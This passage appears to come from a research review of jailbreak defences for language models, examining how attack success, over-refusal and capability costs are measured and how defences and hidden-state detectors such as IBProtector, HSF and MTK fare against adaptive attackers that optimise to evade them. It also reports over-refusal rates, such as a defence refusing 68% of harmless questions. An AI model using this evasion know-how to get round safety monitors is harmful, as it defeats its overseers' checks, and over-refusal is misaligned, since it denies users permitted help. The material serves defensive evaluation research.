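Nguyen and colleagues avoided most of this repetition by using 50 distinct requests. With so few requests, however, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

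Feng and colleagues averaged Safe Transformer's results over three red-team question sets, giving each set equal weight despite their different sizes. Each question in DangerousQA therefore counted two and a half times as much as one in AdversarialQA, the set on which the defence did worst. *JailMeter* notes that existing sets also tend to cover types of harm unevenly, so a few common types can dominate the result.

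### Measures of cost

The simplest measure of cost is the share of ordinary questions that the model still answers. Liu and colleagues measured this with 230 trivia questions. Over-refusal mostly affects harmless requests that sound dangerous, and trivia contains very few of them.

Suppose a defence refuses 68% of harmless questions that sound dangerous and answers everything else. If one trivia question in 100 sounds dangerous, a set of 230 contains two or three, and the defence refuses one or two of them. Its trivia score falls by about 0.7 percentage points, which is too little to distinguish from chance. A larger trivia set would measure that drop more precisely but still wouldn't show that the defence refuses 68% of the harmless questions that sound dangerous.

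XSTest can reveal refusals of harmless prompts because its 250 harmless prompts all contain sensitive words or ambiguous phrasing. Safe Transformer's 68% refusal rate came from this test. OKTest has 300 similar prompts. Neither set measures the refusal rate for a typical user, who asks such questions only occasionally.

Capability benchmarks measure whether a defence has made the model's answers worse. MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and GSM8K's test set has 1,319 school mathematics problems. GSM8K is often more sensitive, because one mistake in a multi-step solution can make the final answer wrong. AlpacaEval compares two models' answers to general instructions and reports how often one model's answer is judged better, where 50% means the models are equally good.

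Perplexity is a weaker measure because it can favour refusals, as it did for Teo and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A stock refusal in which every token has a probability of 0.95 therefore has a perplexity of 1.05, while a useful answer in which every token has a probability of 0.7 scores worse, at 1.43.

Measurements of delay can mislead in a similar way. Refusals are short, so a defence that refuses more can appear faster when researchers measure seconds per prompt. Measuring tokens per second avoids this problem but can miss the time a filter takes before the answer begins.

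### Current practice

*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses most of these measures. Its defence monitors how widely the model spreads its attention while answering, compared with when it read the prompt. When the spread grows, the defence shrinks or reverses the update that one layer makes to the hidden state, without compressing anything.

The researchers tested the defence against seven sets of jailbreaks, using the same prompts and decoding settings for every defence. GPT-4o judged the answers. It counted any reply that didn't substantively answer a harmless request as over-refusal, so nonsensical replies to these requests count against a defence. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

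| Defence | Attacks blocked | Harmless requests refused | AlpacaEval wins against the undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1% | 5.6% | 50.0% |
| ROSE | 79.9% | 9.5% | 2.8% |
| AdaSteer | 91.9% | 2.1% | 50.0% |
| TERM | 97.0% | 1.4% | 50.5% |
| TERM without the comparison with the prompt | 93.7% | 77.8% | – |
| TERM without its memory of earlier steps | 94.0% | 83.4% | – |

The two incomplete versions of TERM would look excellent if the paper reported only attack results. The refusal tests also miss a different problem with ROSE. It answers about 90% of the harmless requests, but its answers to general instructions are almost always judged worse than the undefended model's.

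TERM reduced speed by about 6%. It lowered GSM8K scores by 0.1 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the model, and had little effect on MMLU scores.

TERM's lead over AdaSteer is less certain than it appears in the table. TERM refused only four fewer of the 550 harmless prompts than AdaSteer did (8 against 12). For one of the seven attacks, the three main models blocked no attempts without a defence, while the nine models in a further experiment blocked at least 91%, also without a defence. The prompts or the judging may have differed between the two experiments. Leaving this attack out reduces TERM's lead from 5.1 to 3.2 percentage points on Llama and makes the two defences about equal on Gemma-2-9B.

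Averages can also hide new failures. Dang and colleagues report that on Qwen3-14B, TERM blocked 103 of 650 attacks that had succeeded before, but let through 56 that the undefended model had blocked. They leave testing against attacks adapted to the defence for future work.

### Why the published rates cannot be ranked

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on rates that are not comparable. The tests of the defences described here differ in nearly every respect.

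| Defence | Models | Attack | Main result reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Vicuna-13B, LLaMA-2-7B | AdvBench jailbreaks prepared against undefended models | Share of answers without a refusal phrase |
| Feng and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | Three question sets, asked directly and in three fixed formats | Average success rate over the sets |
| Teo and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Gemma-1.1-7B, Qwen2-7B | White-box changes to hidden states | Share refused, and share refused or answered safely |
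| Rosati and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples | Average harmfulness score |
| Dang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B | Seven sets of jailbreaks | Share that GPT-4o judged blocked |

A low rate in one row may reflect a model with stronger safety training, a weaker attack or a stricter judge. Rosati and colleagues' score is an average, not a rate, so a score of 0.12 could come from a few very harmful answers or many mildly harmful ones.

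Judge errors also distort comparisons of percentage reductions. If a judge wrongly counts 5% of failed attacks as successes, two perfect defences can appear to differ. When the true attack success rate without a defence is 20%, the measured rate falls from 24% to 5%, a reduction of 79%. When the true rate is 90%, the measured rate falls from 90.5% to 5%, a reduction of 94%. The second defence looks better only because its undefended model was easier to attack.

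## Whether the defences hold against attackers who adapt

Most attack success rates for jailbreak defences come from prompts that researchers prepared against an undefended model. A real attacker can send prompts to the defended system, see which ones fail and change them. Adaptive attacks, designed or optimised with the defence in place, measure how much protection remains against such an attacker.

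### Prepared attacks and obscured gradients

Almost any change to a prepared prompt can make it fail, even a change unrelated to harm. A filter that deleted every fifth word would score well on a test with prepared prompts because it would disrupt many of them, but an attacker who wrote new prompts with the filter running might easily succeed. A low success rate for prepared prompts therefore shows that the defence disrupts existing attacks, but is little evidence that it would stop new ones.

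Optimising an attack against the defence is a better test, but the attack can fail for reasons unrelated to safety. White-box attackers often rely on gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. A defence has obscured gradients when harmful inputs still exist but the gradients no longer lead to them.

For example, suppose an attacker controls one number, t, and the model complies whenever t is above 3. The probability of compliance is 0 below 3 and 1 above it, so the slope is zero everywhere except at t = 3. An attacker who starts at t = 0 and follows the slope never moves, so the test records a success rate of 0%, even though trying t = 4 would succeed at once.

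Bottlenecks are prone to this problem because they limit information with noise or hard choices. Noise makes gradients vary from one run to the next, and a hard choice makes most of them zero. IBProtector draws a random mask, and Safe Transformer sets its safety bit by comparing a score with zero. If attacks on either defence rarely succeed, the defence may have removed the route to harmful output, or the attacks may have failed to find it.

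### The precedent in image classifiers

Researchers have already had to revise similar claims about image classifiers. In 2016, Alemi and colleagues reported that their variational bottleneck made a classifier more robust to deliberately altered images. The survey *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) repeated this as one of the method's advantages. Fischer and Alemi then reported that a variant, the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB), could outperform adversarial training (training a network on attacked images) without losing ordinary accuracy.

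InfoBERT (2021) also applied the idea to text, adding a bottleneck penalty to the training of BERT, a language model often used for text classification. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (2022) placed a bottleneck layer after BERT's output to filter out "non-robust features", patterns that help with prediction but are easy for an attacker to disturb.

Korshunova, Stutz, Alemi and colleagues retested the image claims with stronger white-box attacks in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021). They used the original design in their tests on handwritten digits.

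One check allowed the attacker to change every pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is enough to turn every image the same grey, so no classifier should beat the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. Some bottleneck networks stayed above 10% against a single-step attack of this size. The attack must have missed changes that would have lowered accuracy further, which is a sign of obscured gradients.

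Another test limited the changes to 0.2 but allowed 40 steps and repeated the attack from different random starting points. The accuracy of the bottleneck networks fell to zero as the number of restarts increased.

A common 20-step attack also overstated robustness in tests on small colour photographs. Under that attack, some undefended networks outperformed an adversarially trained network with a published accuracy of 45.8%. Under a combination of stronger attacks, with up to 200 steps and ten restarts, the undefended networks scored 0%. The best CEB network scored 15.8%, compared with over 90% on unaltered images. Results varied widely between CEB networks that differed only in their random seed.

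Korshunova and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks alone are not a strong defence and that obscured gradients probably inflated the earlier results. They could not establish whether bottlenecks reliably improve on an undefended network, although some CEB networks did significantly better on the photographs.

They also built a toy problem in which a bottleneck should help. The label is +1 or −1, and the input is two numbers. The first, x₁, always has the same sign as the label and a size of up to 10. The second, x₂, has the same sign as the label 90% of the time and a size of up to 1. The best bottleneck would keep one bit, the sign of x₁. An attacker who could change each number by up to 1 would then succeed in at most 10% of cases, when x₁ is close to zero. But the trained bottleneck also relied on x₂, so changing x₂ by 1 was enough to make it predict the wrong label. The researchers could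 not say whether the cause was imperfect training, the approximate objective or something else.

The objective also has a more basic weakness, because its compression term is an average over the training data. If 999 ordinary inputs each use 10 bits and one unusual input uses 1,000, the average is still only about 11 bits. An attacker can choose unusual inputs, which may not appear in the training data. Korshunova and colleagues cite a similar explanation for failures of variational autoencoders, whose training does not control how the encoder behaves on inputs unlike real data.

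A discrete code avoids this problem because its limit applies to every input. But an attacker may still be able to choose which code gets through. Safe Transformer's classifier passes on a single bit, so an attacker only needs a prompt that makes that bit come out as "safe".

Papers continued to claim robustness after 2021. *IB-RAR* (2023), for example, reports that a bottleneck penalty makes image classifiers more robust with or without adversarial training.

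### IBProtector's adaptive test

Liu and colleagues tested IBProtector against an attacker who could respond to it. They ran PAIR, which only needs to send prompts and read the answers, on 50 requests with each filter in place. PAIR could try up to 60 prompts per request, three in each of 20 iterations. The table compares the resulting attack success rates, in per cent, with those for PAIR prompts prepared against the undefended models.

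| Defence | Vicuna, prepared | Vicuna, adaptive | LLaMA-2, prepared | LLaMA-2, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 92 | 67.5 | 52 |
| SmoothLLM, one copy | 68.3 | 96 | 43.3 | 52 |
| RA-LLM | 34.2 | 90 | 40.0 | 58 |
| Semantic smoothing | 20.0 | 86 | 40.8 | 44 |
| IBProtector | 19.2 | 52 | 16.7 | 36 |

On Vicuna, semantic smoothing and IBProtector had looked equally good against prepared prompts, but in the adaptive test, attacks succeeded 43 times out of 50 against semantic smoothing and 26 out of 50 against IBProtector. SmoothLLM and RA-LLM gave no measurable protection on either model.

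IBProtector was the best of the four defences, but it was much less effective against the adaptive attack. It reduced the success rate of prepared prompts by 78% on Vicuna and 75% on LLaMA-2, but reduced the adaptive attack's success rate by only 43% and 31%.

The results on 50 requests are also uncertain. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the filter, and the two sets of attempts are independent, the standard error of the difference is

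SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/50 + p₂(1 − p₂)/50]

For Vicuna, the standard error is 8.0 percentage points. The fall of 40 points is about 5 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24 to 56 points, so it is very unlikely to be chance. For LLaMA-2, the standard error is 9.8 points and the fall of 16 points is about 1.6 standard errors. The interval is −3 to 35 points, so IBProtector may have made no difference on this model.

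A paired analysis might give a clearer answer if both runs used the same 50 requests. On LLaMA-2, successes fell from 26 to 18. If IBProtector blocked eight attacks that had worked and let through no new ones, a split at least that one-sided would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If it blocked 12 and let through four new ones, such a split would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The paper does not give results for individual requests.

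Liu and colleagues also report that IBProtector raised the average number of attack iterations from 6.1 to 15.6 on Vicuna and from 13.8 to 16.2 on LLaMA-2. It is unclear whether these averages count failed attempts as 20 iterations. If they do, successful attacks on Vicuna took about 5 iterations without IBProtector and 12 (roughly 35 prompts) with it. That is a real increase in effort, but a small one for an automated attack.

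The test does not show how much of the rise in attack success came from adapting. An attacker with 60 attempts would do better than one with a single prepared prompt even without learning from failures, especially because IBProtector draws its mask at random. Sending 60 prepared prompts for each request would have separated the effect of adapting from that of having more attempts. The tests must also have differed in some other way, because the success rate on undefended LLaMA-2 was lower with up to 60 attempts than with one.

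Testing IBProtector against PAIR favoured the defence, because its extractor had been trained on 400 PAIR prompts labelled with refusals. The three attacks that were new to the extractor all used prompts prepared in advance, so there is no result for an attack that was both unfamiliar and adaptive.

Liu and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as exploiting each defence's weak points, but PAIR had no access to the extractor or its mask. Their "white-box attacks" are prompts prepared against the undefended target model, in some cases with access to its weights. They report no attack that used the weights of both the extractor and the target. Such a test was feasible, because IBProtector's training passes gradients through both models.

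Nobody appears to have published an independent re-test of IBProtector, but there are broader comparisons of jailbreak defences. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) describes two, one with nine attacks and seven defences and the other with 19 attacks and nine defences. It notes that such studies consistently find no defence that is best in every case.

### Tests of the other bottleneck defences

The other defences faced very different kinds of attacker, and few of the tests were clearly adaptive.

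| Defence | Attacker's access | Did the attack adapt? | Outcome with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Transformer | Prompts | No, four fixed formats | 0–20.4% of attacks succeeded |
| Teo and colleagues' autoencoder | Weights and hidden states | Probably recomputed, but not redesigned | Refused 95% of harmful requests on Llama-2, 82% on Gemma and 23% on Qwen2 |
| Teo and colleagues' attention projection | Weights and hidden states | As above | Refused 94%, 90% and 89% |
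| Ready-made sparse autoencoders | Weights, 500 steps | Unclear, because the text and a caption disagree | Median success fell from 55.0% to 19.05% |
| Representation Noising | Weights and fine-tuning | Partly, through other learning rates and datasets | Harmfulness of about 0.1 in the main tests, but 0.74 in some variations |
| Penalty on the last hidden state | Fine-tuning data | No | 5.7% of answers were harmful |

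Feng and colleagues suggest that Safe Transformer's bottleneck prevents manipulation through prompts, because two of the jailbreak formats hardly ever worked. But neither format was designed to get past the encoder. The suffix format worked better than the others, and it would probably work better still if an attacker could observe refusals and revise it.

Teo and colleagues' tests are stronger because the attacker had access to the defended model's hidden states, although the attacker looked for only one linear direction.

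### Detectors that read hidden states

The closest available evidence on Safe Transformer's classifier comes from other systems that detect jailbreaks from a model's internal values. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attacked four of these systems in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. Three use hidden states, and the fourth, GradSafe, uses gradients. The attacker had full access to the model and the detector, and optimised each attack to jailbreak the model and avoid detection.

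The researchers set each detector to flag 5% of ordinary prompts. They distinguish the attack success rate, which counts every jailbreak, from the evasion success rate, which counts only those the detector misses:

evasion success rate = attack success rate × (1 − detection rate)

Against HiddenDetect, for example, the attack success rate was 81% on Llama-2 and 90% on Vicuna. The detector caught 4% of the attack prompts on Llama-2 and none on Vicuna, so the evasion success rates were 78% and 90%. The last row of the table covers MTK, the researchers' own detector.

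| Detector | Detected on Llama-2, ordinary attack | Detected on Llama-2, adaptive attack | Evasion success, Llama-2 | Evasion success, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 78% | 90% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 62% | 92% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 48% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 50% | 81% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 17% | 13% |

(The paper's text implies that both tests used the same attack prompts, but a caption and the large differences in detection suggest that the first used ordinary ones.)

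HSF is the most relevant comparison for Safe Transformer's encoder, because both are small classifiers that take a model's hidden states as input. On Vicuna, HSF detected none of the adaptive attacks. This result may not carry over exactly, since HSF uses the last layer and Safe Transformer uses a middle one, but it gives little reason to expect a learned safety score to withstand an attacker who can see the score.

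MTK compares a new prompt's hidden states at every layer with those of 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. At each layer, it ranks all 1,600 by their distance from the new prompt and records the average rank of the ten nearest harmless ones. A separate program, trained on harmless prompts, flags unusual sequences of these averages.

Ranking has no useful gradient, so the attacks on MTK could not use its gradients directly. Zhang and colleagues instead tried three substitute objectives on Llama-2, running each at nine settings for 1,000 steps. The evasion success rate never exceeded 19%. In one series, the setting that gave most weight to evasion reduced detection to 29%, but only 21% of the attacks then jailbroke the model. This suggests that avoiding detection made the attacks less effective, which is more encouraging than a low success rate alone.

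These results still call for caution because all three objectives relied on gradients of a substitute, and a detector without useful gradients raises the same concern as the image classifiers did. The sample may also have been small. For two of the objectives, 17 of the 18 published detection rates correspond to a whole number of detections out of 21, which suggests about 21 attacks per setting. With that many attacks, the 76% in the table, which is one of these rates, would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

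The evasion formula also assumes that jailbreaking the model and avoiding the detector are independent. On Llama-2, the attack succeeded 72% of the time and the detector missed 24% of attacks. If every attack it missed also jailbroke the model, the evasion success rate would be 24%. On Vicuna, the rate could be at most 15%, so MTK would still do much better than the other detectors. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack might keep hidden states close to harmless ones at every layer and still produce harmful answers.

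### What a sufficient test would contain

An adequate test would optimise the attack through the whole defended system, including any filter, mask or detector, and judge the final answer by its content. A white-box attacker would have access to the weights of every part. The test should also include attacks that do not need gradients. If an attacker who can only send prompts does better than one with full access, the gradients are probably misleading.

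If a defence was trained against an attacker, it needs to be tested against a new attacker trained from scratch on the finished defence. Noorbakhsh and colleagues' experiment with residual adapters showed this.

Testing a defence against one adaptive attack is not enough, as two defences against prompt injection illustrate. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. *SpanGuard* (2026) tested its defence and a rival, AttriGuard, with two adaptive searches. The first succeeded 12.9% of the time against SpanGuard and 9.7% against AttriGuard, while the second succeeded 0.0% and 19.4% of the time. Which defence did better therefore depended on the search. These percentages match 4, 3, 0 and 6 successes out of 31, so the first difference may be a single case.

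*BASIS* (2026) tests a defence that reads a model's attention. Ordinary attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time. In adaptive tests with full access and 50 samples per setting, attacks succeeded 24.0% of the time in one setting and never in the others. Averaging over the settings would understate the risk, because an attacker can choose the one that works best.

Researchers should also report attack success at several budgets, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 prompts per request. IBProtector's results cover one prompt and up to 60, so we can't tell whether the success rate would have levelled off after that. Studies also need enough requests to detect a difference. A test with independent samples needs about 150 requests in each group, three times as many as Liu and colleagues used, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 52% to 36% at the 5% significance level.

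To show that compression is responsible for any protection, researchers need to run the same adaptive attacks on the defence and on a control without compression, such as a full-width module or a plain classifier trained on the same labels.

These results should be reported with over-refusal rates measured at the same settings, because almost any defence can block more attacks by refusing more prompts. MTK caught 93% of attacks from one ordinary method when allowed to flag 5% of harmless prompts, but only 19% when limited to 0.1%. For a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day, those limits would allow 50,000 and 1,000 wrongly flagged prompts a day.

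No published test of a bottleneck defence meets all these requirements. No developer is known to have used one of these defences in a public product, which might have provided evidence from real attackers. Feng and colleagues describe Safe Transformer as an early exploration, and they tested it on only one small model.
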